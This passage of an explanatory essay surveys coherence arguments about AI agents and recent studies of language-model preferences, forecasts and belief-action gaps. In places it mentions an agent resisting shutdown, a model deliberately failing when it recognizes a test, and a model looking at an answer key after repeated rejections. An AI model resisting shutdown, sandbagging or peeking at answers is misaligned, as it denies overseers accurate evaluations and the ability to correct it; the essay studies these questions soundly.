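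Most training of this kind moves in small steps. Russo shows that REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, is success conditioning in which the model generates fresh answers after every small update. Many methods also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. *Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal result of such training as the starting model conditioned on success, with a temperature that controls how much weight wrong answers keep. At a temperature of 1, a wrong answer keeps 37% of the weight it would have had if it were right, and at 0.1 it keeps about 1/22,000.

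Their method also shows that internal consistency guarantees little. They calculate the value of a partial answer by adding up how much more likely the trained model is than the starting model to write each token. These values satisfy a standard consistency equation at every token before the last, whatever the model's parameters are, so an untrained model passes this test as easily as an excellent one. Only a comparison with the actual reward at the end can distinguish them. The equation averages over the starting model's choices, so it is a different test from κ. In programming contests, models trained this way were more likely than models trained with PPO to solve a problem within ten attempts.

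An early misjudgment can also become permanent. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study a simplified model that selects one operation at each step and trains on its own correct answers. Training reinforces an operation if selecting it makes success more likely than not selecting it, given how the model currently behaves at the other steps. For the coin-tosser in the race, success is only two-thirds as likely with the ridge as without it, so the first update makes choosing the ridge less likely. If the correct operations have the advantage throughout, training finds the whole correct sequence. If the starting model is poor, training can settle on a worse sequence. The model selects each operation using only the step number, not the text so far, so it is in much the same position as the man with the key.

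The condition that every action has some probability is not very useful for real language models. They give nearly every possible answer a nonzero probability, but many answers are too rare to turn up in training. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), four training methods learned nothing on a task the starting model never solved, but all four succeeded on a version it solved about 20% of the time.

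But a few failed attempts don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) followed 3,795 problems that a model had failed in all of its first eight attempts. By the end of training, the model had solved about 65% of them at least once. Some of these successes may simply come from more attempts, since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail eight attempts in a row about two-thirds of the time. Networks can also improve on one problem by practicing others, whereas the runner learns about the ridge only by going there.

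*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan et al., 2025) compared models before and after this kind of training, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Training made the models much more reliable at producing solutions they could already find. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, one model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 12% to 96%, but it could solve every puzzle within 2,048 attempts even before training. Another model, across all the questions, gained 48 that it could solve within the allowed attempts and lost 175. Exact success conditioning on each question wouldn't cause such losses, because it never lowers the chance of success.

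Some of the narrowing resembles what happens to the underconfident runner. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), training made models less likely to start alternative solutions to arithmetic problems, but they could still complete those solutions when researchers supplied the opening. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports a more serious problem, in which training sometimes reinforced the model's most likely wrong answer when correct answers were rare at the start.

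A more direct approach is to train a model to forecast its own later actions. In *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on its own successful runs to predict the sequence of actions that followed each point. In use, the agent still chose one action at a time. Across five benchmarks, it did better overall than agents trained with GRPO, a common method that compares several attempts at the same task. On one benchmark of simulated science tasks, it learned up to twice as efficiently. Better self-forecasts may explain the gain, but predicting whole sequences also gives the model more to learn from in each run.

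## What coherence arguments say about AI agents

Training an agent on its own actions can make it more coherent, at least for a while. According to an older argument in AI safety, any sufficiently capable AI will be coherent, however its developers trained it. "Coherent" has a different meaning in that argument, where it describes an agent whose choices fit together so well that it acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it.

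### Paying to go in circles

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an informal version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose a man prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He has a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. He then accepts a free swap to onion, and another back to mushroom. He ends up with the slice he started with and one penny less. This is a *dominated strategy*, because keeping the slice would have been better for him in one respect and worse in none.

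Inconsistent trade-offs are wasteful in the same way. A hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget has to act as if a life had a single price. If he spends $1,000,000 on a transplant that saves one person and skips $10,000 of hygiene training that would save a hundred, he could save more people by moving money from the transplant to the training. He doesn't need to have a price in mind, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't determine whose lives he should value.

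The argument for expected utility uses gambles. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If u is the utility of each prize and winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference means that

u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million)

Halving both sides gives 0.5 × u($1 million) > 0.45 × u($5 million), which contradicts the second preference.

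Yudkowsky uses a coin and a switch to show how this loses money. If the coin lands heads, the person gets nothing. If it lands tails, they get a sure $1 million if the switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to move it to B, because they prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the coin lands tails, they pay another penny to move it back.

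However, someone who could predict their own behavior would keep both pennies. They would see that they'd move the switch back after tails, so moving it first would achieve nothing. They'd leave it at A, even though they would prefer B if they could commit to it. Their preferences still don't fit any utility function, but they avoid a certain loss. The woman with the unpleasant task planned in the same way.

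Yudkowsky acknowledges that these examples are intuitive arguments rather than proofs, and that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. His conclusion is mainly about how a powerful AI will look to people. If they can't find any way in which it defeats its own purposes, they may as well model it as maximizing expected utility.

### Is there a theorem?

Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has the strongest reputation for showing this, but it proves only that preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms. It doesn't cover dominated strategies, so a separate argument is needed to show that violating an axiom leads to one.

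*Dutch book* arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain only beliefs. For example, an agent that gives heads a probability of 60% and tails 70% would value a bet that returns 0.8 apples on either heads or tails at 1.04 apples, so it would give up one apple for the bet. The *complete class theorem*, which Yudkowsky considers the real argument, connects expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

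Suppose a woman has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose the egg. If she still prefers neither even with the extra dollar, she has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, and her preferences are incomplete.

This seems to make her exploitable. She might swap the egg for the album, then pay a dollar to swap the album back for the egg. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up a dollar poorer. Thornley's solution is that she should never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. She turned down the egg without a fee, so she keeps the album.

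Thornley shows that the rule never makes her act against her preferences if she knows which trades are coming, can predict her own choices, and has transitive strict preferences (if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z). Suppose she can take A now or choose between B and C later. The rule would make her act against her preferences if it excluded B for being worse than A and left her with C, which she likes less than B. But then B and C would both be worse than A, so she would have taken A at the start. She does need to remember what she has turned down, because if she forgot about the egg, she could still lose the dollar.

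Critics reply that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly and that other results about consistent choice deserve the name. They also point out that an agent following the rule will act increasingly as if it had complete preferences, because each choice limits later ones. Both points are reasonable, but neither provides the missing theorem. It matters whether capable agents can have gaps in their preferences, because an agent with a gap between continuing to run and being shut down might have no reason to give up anything to prevent a shutdown.

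### Every policy is optimal for some reward

Even if capable agents maximize something, we can't predict anything about their behavior from that alone, because whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that exact history above all others. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits this objection to Rohin Shah, who raised it in 2018.

For deterministic policies the proof is short. Take any such policy π and define a reward that penalizes every departure from it:

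r(s, a) = 0 if a = π(s), and −1 otherwise

Following π always earns 0, and no policy can earn more because no reward is positive. So π is optimal, even in random environments. The policy is also greedy on its own Q-function in every state, since the action it picks is worth 0 and any other action is worth −1. If the policy depends on the agent's whole history, the same proof works with the history in place of the state.

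Under this reward, the resigned agent is a perfect runner, and going down into the chasm is the right move for anyone on the ridge. (Paying 1 for each matching action, instead of charging for mismatches, wouldn't always work. If a wrong move led to a longer run, the agent could give up one payment now to collect several later.)

Randomized policies need a different construction, because an ordinary reward can make a random choice optimal only if the actions tie. As noted earlier, rewarding each action with the logarithm of its own probability makes any policy optimal for return plus entropy. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) gives a similar result for an agent that maximizes reward minus α times its KL divergence from a reference policy p. Any policy q is then optimal for the reward

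r(s, a) = α × (log q(a|s) − log p(a|s))

For a single choice, this reward reduces the objective of any candidate policy q′ to −α × KL(q′ ‖ q), which is highest when q′ = q. If p gives each route a 50% chance and α = 1, a runner who takes the ridge 40% of the time and the forest otherwise is optimal for a reward of −0.22 on the ridge and 0.18 in the forest.

A pattern that looks like exploitation may be what the agent wants. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace's reply to Shah at AI Impacts, gives the example of a round trip by plane. The passenger pays an airline to end up where they started, but they haven't lost out if they wanted the trip. Similarly, the man with the pizza may enjoy swapping slices.

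Grace nevertheless argues that the coherence arguments reveal a pressure toward goal-directed behavior. If an agent cares about something and notices that its choices work against that goal, it has a reason to change them. Other defenders point out that developers usually grade agents on results during training, so an agent that wastes effort going in circles gets lower grades, even if some strange reward would make the circles optimal. This is a good reason to expect trained agents to pursue outcomes, but it depends on how people train them, and consistency alone doesn't imply that they will.

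### Stored values that agree with one another

One way to give the claim some content is to restrict what the reward can depend on. Wentworth, in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, counts only the final outcome. In his example, a player starts with a number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it, choosing among four operations each time. Only the last number scores. The player stores a value for every number at every turn, namely the best final score they can still reach. From 23, the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so

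V(23, turn 5) = the highest of V(23), V(25), V(22) and V(70) at turn 6

If the stored values violate this condition, they aren't correct for any scoring of the final numbers. A player who always moves to the highest stored value gets the best possible result if the values satisfy the condition everywhere and the last entries match the true scores.

This test is stricter than κ because it covers states the agent never visits. The resigned agent's value of 0 for the ridge fails the test because the best outcome available from there is worth 1.

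When an agent doesn't store values, we can ask whether any values would justify its policy. Suppose an agent trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. If it made each trade to get something it valued more, each item would have to be worth more than itself, which is impossible. The only alternative is that the agent values all three equally, and then the values don't explain its choices.

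How much this test rules out depends on the environment. A comment under Wentworth's post points out that every deterministic policy passes if there is only one route to each state, as in the mountain race. To justify the resigned agent's policy, we can value "forest, then up" at 3, "ridge, then down" at 2 and the other two endings at 1. The forest is then worth 3 and the ridge 2, so every choice the agent makes is best. Another comment objects to counting only final outcomes, since a person may want to get out of debt eventually and also to act honorably along the way.

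The table compares this use of "coherent" with the others.

| What is coherent | What it depends on | Does it ensure a high return on the designer's reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences with no exploitable cycles | The agent's own preferences | No, because the agent may want something else |
| Behavior that is optimal for some reward | Which rewards we allow | No; if we allow any reward, every deterministic policy qualifies |
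| Stored values that agree with one another | The environment, with only final outcomes counting | Only if all the values agree, the final ones match the designer's reward, and the agent follows them |
| A policy that agrees with its own soft Q-function | A stated reward, a choice rule and the states the agent visits | Not always; the resigned agent qualifies and loses one race in four |

A January 2026 account of self-improvement uses the word in yet another way, for how short a description of a system's behavior can be.

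### Measuring goal-directedness

Since every deterministic policy is optimal for some reward, another approach is to ask how many rewards each policy is optimal for. To score a policy, we draw rewards at random, find the best policy for each, and see how often it is the one we are scoring. We then divide that frequency by the chance of picking the same policy at random.

Suppose a robot is in one of two rooms. In each round it can stay or move to the other room, and its goal is to maximize its long-run average reward. It has four deterministic policies. In the first column of scores below, each of the four actions (staying in or leaving either room) gets an independent random reward between −1 and 1. In the second, one randomly selected action earns a point and the others earn nothing.

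| Policy | Score, all actions rewarded | Score, one action rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Go to room A and stay there | 1.42 | 1 |
| Go to room B and stay there | 1.42 | 1 |
| Keep moving between rooms | 1.17 | 2 |
| Stay in whichever room it is in | 0 | 0 |

A robot that never moves scores zero, because one of the rooms is almost always worth moving to. So the measure distinguishes between policies, but its ranking of the others depends on how we draw the rewards. Some researchers prefer simple rewards, such as those that give reward for very few actions, because any behavior can look rational under an elaborate enough reward. In this example, preferring simple rewards reverses the ranking of settling in one room and constantly moving.

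The score also depends on the structure of the task. If every action in the mountain race gets an independent random reward, all eight policies score exactly 1, because the two trails are symmetrical. Exact counts are impractical in larger tasks, but the score can be estimated with a classifier that estimates the probability, c, that a policy came from a random reward. If half the policies in the starting mix came from random rewards and half did not, the estimated score is c/(1 − c).

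MacDermott and colleagues took a different approach in 2024, using maximum-entropy policies. Their kind of measure starts with a stated goal and asks how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues the goal than by guessing at random. If π_δ is the maximum-entropy policy for the goal at temperature δ, and there are n actions in each state, the score is the highest value, over all temperatures, of

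E[ Σₜ ( log π_δ(aₜ|sₜ) − log(1/n) ) ]

Suppose the goal is to win the race, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. An agent that goes over the ridge and then up scores 2 log 2, or about 1.39, the highest possible score for two choices. An agent that takes the forest scores about 0.06, and the coin-tosser scores zero. The forest agent's score is the same whether it would go up or down on the ridge, because the measure depends only on what the agent does. If we allowed any reward as the goal, we could again choose one that penalizes every departure from the agent's policy, so every deterministic policy would get the highest score.

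Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measure success on a fixed reward more directly. They call an action perfectly rational if it has the highest value under an optimal policy in the environment where the agent is deployed. They define the loss from any other action as the difference between its value and the highest value, and add up these losses over the agent's run.

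At the start of the race, the ridge is worth 1 under an optimal policy and the forest is worth 3/4. The resigned and underconfident agents both lose 1/4 there and nothing afterwards. Their total loss equals their shortfall from the best return, as it always does in a task with a fixed number of steps. The measure therefore detects the failure that κ misses in the resigned agent. But calculating it requires the optimal values, and anyone who knew those could use them to choose the right actions.

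Because these values are usually unknown in deployment, Qian and colleagues study how far the loss in deployment can differ from the average loss in training. The difference depends on how much the environment changes and how well the algorithm generalizes from limited training. Their bound on the part due to environmental change grows with the square of the length of a run. In experiments on two small navigation tasks, changes in the environment made agents less rational, while regularization and training in varied environments helped.

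### Capability, goals and safety

Failing a coherence test can be informative. In a deterministic environment, a policy with infinite incoherence under the greedy rule can't be optimal for the reward used in the test. Passing is much less informative. An object that can do only one thing is coherent under any reward, and an agent can be coherent because it correctly expects to fail at anything difficult.

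Poor results don't show that an agent has no stable goal, either. The resigned agent always wants to win. If it learned to go up on the ridge, it would start taking the ridge trail, although its goal hadn't changed. Similarly, an AI system might avoid a long project because it expects to make a mistake halfway through. A small improvement in its later steps could then greatly change what it attempts. An agent can also do poorly on the designer's reward and excellently on some other reward.

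A goal-conditioned agent underrates plans that need several good moves in a row, and Douglas and colleagues conclude that agents built this way will face limits even at scale. Leaving this incoherence in place might therefore seem safer, because it would hinder ambitious plans.

The brake would be unreliable even without further training. In the ten-round card game, the goal-conditioned agent rarely picks the winning opening, but it always wins when it does. If a harmful plan had the same structure, the agent would start it about four times in a thousand attempts and finish it each time. A person could also start the plan and let the agent take over.

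Retraining the model on its own actions would weaken the brake further. Douglas and colleagues point out that many standard methods for turning predictive models into useful assistants already train on the model's own outputs. They also note that tree search, which game-playing systems use to look ahead, can address incoherence. Karwowski and Douglas suggest adding a penalty for incoherence during training, which could remove it without repeated retraining. Developers who wanted to keep the brake would have to avoid all these methods, even though they make agents more useful.

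## Tests of coherence in language models

To compute κ for a language model, researchers would need its chance of success after every action it could take. This is a short calculation in a small decision problem, but for a model that writes software, it would require having the model finish each half-done project many times. The studies published in 2025 and 2026 measured simpler properties, and only some also measured how well the models did at a task.

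### Stated preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

They then tried to place all the outcomes on one scale of utility. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance that the model chooses x over y is

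P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes are one unit apart and each has a variance of 1/2, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time.

This scale fitted the answers of more capable models better, where capability means the score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Cycles like the one with the pizza slices were also rarer in more capable models, and they made up fewer than 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models. The choices had no right answers, so performance on them could not be measured.

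Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This is a good match if there are many paintings to choose from, but in nearly 40% of answers the model named an option that its own fitted utilities ranked lower.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether such preferences carry over to new cases. For example, if a model prefers a decent generator to some other outcome, it should also prefer an excellent generator to that outcome. They turned 146 of the earlier statements into ladders, each with seven versions that differed in one valued property and ran from worst to best, and kept 100 ladders after checking them. They compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model passes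 on a ladder and statement if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one.

| Model | Passes, reasoning off | Passes, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

GPT-5.4-Mini was more consistent than the larger GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. Reasoning made every GPT-5.4 model more consistent but made GLM-4.5-Hybrid less consistent. The study didn't measure task performance.

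Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, cite both studies to argue that coherence improves with scale and with training. They cite the second mainly for its finding that reasoning reduces incoherence, but that study's results for the GPT-5.4 family count against the claim about scale.

The two studies can give different results because the second test is much stricter. A ladder has six steps, and one dip is enough to fail. A model with an independent 5% chance of a dip at each step would pass only 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% of the time, about GPT-5.4-Mini's score. The fitted scale instead treats an occasional odd answer as random variation.

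The models usually chose the better version when they compared two from the same ladder directly. GPT-5.4 with reasoning did so 99.4% of the time. Its inconsistencies appeared when it compared each version with something unrelated, and a test on a fixed list of outcomes offers few chances to detect them.

A model can also pass the strict test without responding to the ladder. A model that always answered "A" would choose every version exactly half the time, so its rate would never fall and it would pass on every ladder. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but the smallest share of comparisons with a reliable upward trend (58%), so some of its passes may come from choices that hardly depended on the ladder. Such choices can be reasonable, since an unrelated statement may be better than all seven versions. Ajayi and colleagues also report the trends and the direct comparisons,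 which makes these passes easier to spot.

Neither test would detect the resigned agent in the mountain race, because it always prefers winning to losing and a higher chance of winning to a lower one.

### Variation across attempts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts. *Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers differ from their own average. They define *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance:

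error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

In coding tasks, each automated check is scored 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails. If the code passes a particular check with probability p, the average score is p and the variance is p(1 − p). The target is 1, so bias² is (1 − p)². Bias² and variance add up to 1 − p, and dividing the variance by this sum gives an error-incoherence of p.

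| Chance of passing | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

A model that fails every time has the lowest possible error-incoherence, because consistent failure is high bias with low variance. If the right move at the start of the race is to take the ridge, the resigned and underconfident agents both score zero on this measure, because both take the forest every time. The two agents do differ in κ under the greedy rule.

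When there are several checks, two models with the same average score can differ in error-incoherence. A model that always passes one of two checks and never passes the other has an error-incoherence of 0, while a model that passes each check half the time has an error-incoherence of 0.5.

On science questions, coding tasks and multiple-choice questions about AI safety, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because models reason for longer on harder questions. To allow for this, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into shorter and longer ones. The longer attempts were less consistent but about as accurate. This doesn't prove that length causes inconsistency, since a model may take longer because it is switching between answers.

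The effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on question difficulty. In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more accurate on both easy and hard questions. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface, and the larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance.

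Error-incoherence can therefore rise when a model improves. For example, a model that starts to solve a problem it used to fail every time now fails less consistently. The same can happen in the multiple-choice results, although they use a formula based on KL divergence. Hägele and colleagues report accuracy separately, which helps identify these cases.

They also found that averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to their number and leaves bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world often can't average several attempts, because it can't undo the first.

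They conclude that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence supports this best for tasks like the ones they tested, where the right answer is clear and the training goal was roughly the intended one. They acknowledge that a badly chosen training goal would add a bias that doesn't shrink as models improve.

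### Acting on one's own conclusions

κ compares an agent's choices with its own values. The nearest experiments compare what a model does with what it has worked out.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2 27B choose repeatedly among buttons that gave random rewards. They told it to use UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to each button's average reward so far and picks the button with the highest total. The bonus is larger for buttons tried less often. The model wrote out the algorithm, did the calculation and then chose a button.

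The model calculated the right button 87% of the time. Even when it did, it chose the best button it had already tried 58% of the time and the button its calculation favored only 21% of the time. Schmied and colleagues call the first choice greedy, though it isn't greedy with respect to the values the model had just computed.

They measured performance separately, by how much reward the models missed. When they made the 27B model try every button at the start, it performed almost as well as UCB. Its main weakness was therefore that it failed to explore, like the unlucky runner who never goes back to the ridge.

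A correct view of the situation doesn't guarantee good decisions in longer tasks either. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, affected the costs. Each week, the model placed an order and explained what it thought was happening. A skill score of 0 matches a simple rule that ignores every warning sign, and a score of 1 matches a program that draws the best inferences from the information the models also see. (The program knows the exact odds behind the simulation, while the models get only a description.)

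Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each identified between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their skill scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23. Two did worse than the simple rule, even though they named problems slightly faster than the other two and ran out of stock least often in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly. Their records suggest they spent more on protection than it was worth.

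This isn't quite incoherence in the sense of κ, because a model may correctly believe that the port is congested and wrongly believe that air freight at $15 a unit is worth the money. It would then be acting on its own value estimates, which would be wrong. To distinguish this error from incoherence, Deb and Krishnan would have had to ask what the model expected each possible order to cost.

A small gap between what a model knows and what it does can also be misleading. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that in 3.1% to 9.1% of cancer treatment cases, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision didn't follow it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, but only because it committed to an action more readily, often the wrong one.

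In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate a model's values without asking the model for them. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated the model's belief about its position from its internal activity, and inferred how much it valued each position from its moves. The *belief–action gap* is the difference in value, under these estimates, between the best move and the move the model made. Over 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first.

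These values are rough. With four possible moves, they correctly predicted 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after. They also come from the model's own behavior, so an agent that reliably walked away from the goal could seem to value doing so, and its gap would be small. κ avoids this problem because it uses a stated reward. A planning program can find the best moves on the grid, which allows a separate check on performance. At the points tested during its reasoning, the model favored one of these moves 76.7% of the time.

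### Forecasting one's own success

The agents in the mountain race also depend on a forecast of how well they will do later. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, measured the forecast, the choice and the result together. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for an incorrect one. Before each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. On average, half the contracts were within the model's ability, so it would earn nothing by accepting all of them and 50 cents per contract offered by accepting only those it could complete.

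The models mostly acted on their forecasts, accepting contracts when their confidence was above some level and declining the rest. But their forecasts stayed too high even after repeated failures, so their decisions weren't the best available. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose, although it got no better at telling which contracts it could complete.

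There are two reasons to be cautious about how well the choices matched the forecasts. Each model gave its forecast and its decision in the same reply, so it could easily make one fit the other. Barkan and colleagues also fitted the level of confidence to each model's decisions, which allows for any consistent attitude to risk.

Later studies also found overconfidence in longer tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks. A second copy of each model then reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

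| Model | Average forecast | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

*Blind Spots* (2026) compares the success rates that models predicted for themselves before starting command-line tasks. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. On a harder set, they overestimated by 15 and 41 points.

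Goal-conditioned agents, by contrast, underrate their own later moves. The two findings are compatible, since a model's stated forecast may differ from whatever guides its choices. The one exception to the overconfidence came three-quarters of the way through a task, when Claude Opus 4.5 put its chance of success at 17% on average, below the true 27%.

### A test with three scores

A more direct test would combine these measurements. Suppose a coding agent can repair a program either by making a small patch or by rewriting a whole module. Researchers could run separate copies of the agent as follows.

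1. Ask some copies how likely they are to succeed with each option if they do all the remaining work themselves.
2. Leave other copies free to choose, and record which option they take.
3. Make further copies start with each option, let them finish on their own, and record how often they succeed.

The researchers would also need the best success rate anyone has achieved on the task. When they ask the question in the first step, they have to tell the agent that it will continue the work itself. Otherwise, the agent might estimate how well a rewrite would go for a skilled engineer.

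This gives three scores. *Choice against forecast* is the difference between the agent's highest forecast and its forecast for the option it takes. *Forecast against outcome* is the average error in its forecasts. *Return against the best known* is how far its success rate falls below the best achieved.

The table uses invented numbers. The best known method is a rewrite that succeeds 90% of the time. Scores are in percentage points, and 0 is the best score.

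| Agent | Forecast (patch, rewrite) | Measured (patch, rewrite) | Choice | Choice against forecast | Forecast against outcome | Return against best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resigned | 60%, 20% | 60%, 20% | patch | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Underconfident | 60%, 40% | 60%, 90% | patch | 0 | 25 | 30 |
| Overconfident | 60%, 90% | 60%, 20% | rewrite | 0 | 35 | 70 |
| Perverse | 60%, 90% | 60%, 90% | patch | 30 | 0 | 30 |

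Three of these agents choose the patch and succeed equally often, but they need different remedies. The underconfident agent would switch to the rewrite if it accurately estimated its success rate there. The perverse agent already estimates that rate accurately but would have to start acting on the estimate. The resigned agent is perfect on the first two scores and can improve only by getting better at rewriting.

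κ leaves out the forecast and compares the choice directly with the measured success rates. By those rates, the resigned agent takes its better option, and the other three give up 30, 40 and 30 points. So at this decision, κ under the greedy rule would be zero for the resigned agent and infinite for the others. A full calculation would repeat the measurement at every decision the agent reaches.

The contract experiment already comes close to this test. Barkan and colleagues had tried the models on every task beforehand, so they knew which of the declined contracts a model could have completed. But each choice included only one option with an uncertain payoff, because declining always paid nothing.

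The test's main drawback is the number of runs it needs. With 100 runs per option, the standard error of the difference between two success rates near 50% is about 7 points, so the test couldn't reliably distinguish 60% from 50%. An option that failed in all 100 runs might still have a success rate of up to about 3%.

### What can distort the scores

The wording of a question can change the forecast. Kaddour and colleagues found that asking a reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. In one case, the forecast for a piece of incorrect work fell from 85% to 25%. With GPT-5.2-Codex, asking for bugs lowered forecasts for good and bad work about equally, so it didn't help tell them apart. An agent could therefore seem to follow its forecast under one wording and ignore it under another, so researchers should try several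 wordings and report the range.

Forcing an agent to take an option may also change what it does next. While gpt-oss-20b was still reasoning, Okcu and colleagues added a sentence stating that its second choice was correct. The model always switched to the suggested action if it had given its eventual action a probability below 70%, and it switched 62.5% of the time if that probability was 95% or above. A neutral sentence changed its preference in 9.6% of cases. Writing "I will rewrite the module" into an agent's reasoning could therefore affect more than its first step. Carrying out that step in the program itself and letting the agent continue from there would be safer, though the agent might still behave differently after a step it didn't choose.

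A model may also act differently if it recognizes a test. For example, a model that deliberately failed whenever researchers made it attempt a rewrite, and forecast that failure, would look just like the resigned agent. Recent events also affect a model's behavior. Jhaveri and colleagues point out that tests usually start with a fresh copy of a model, which has no history of success or failure. When they repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers, the rate at which it looked at an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Scores from fresh copies may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent behaves late in a long, frustrating job.

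Finally, making the agent start a rewrite tests only the path it then follows. If the rewrite allows two designs, the agent might always pick the one it does worse with. Its results with the other design, like those of any unvisited state, would remain unknown until someone made it try that design too. The third score would reveal the loss only if another agent or a person had already succeeded with that design.
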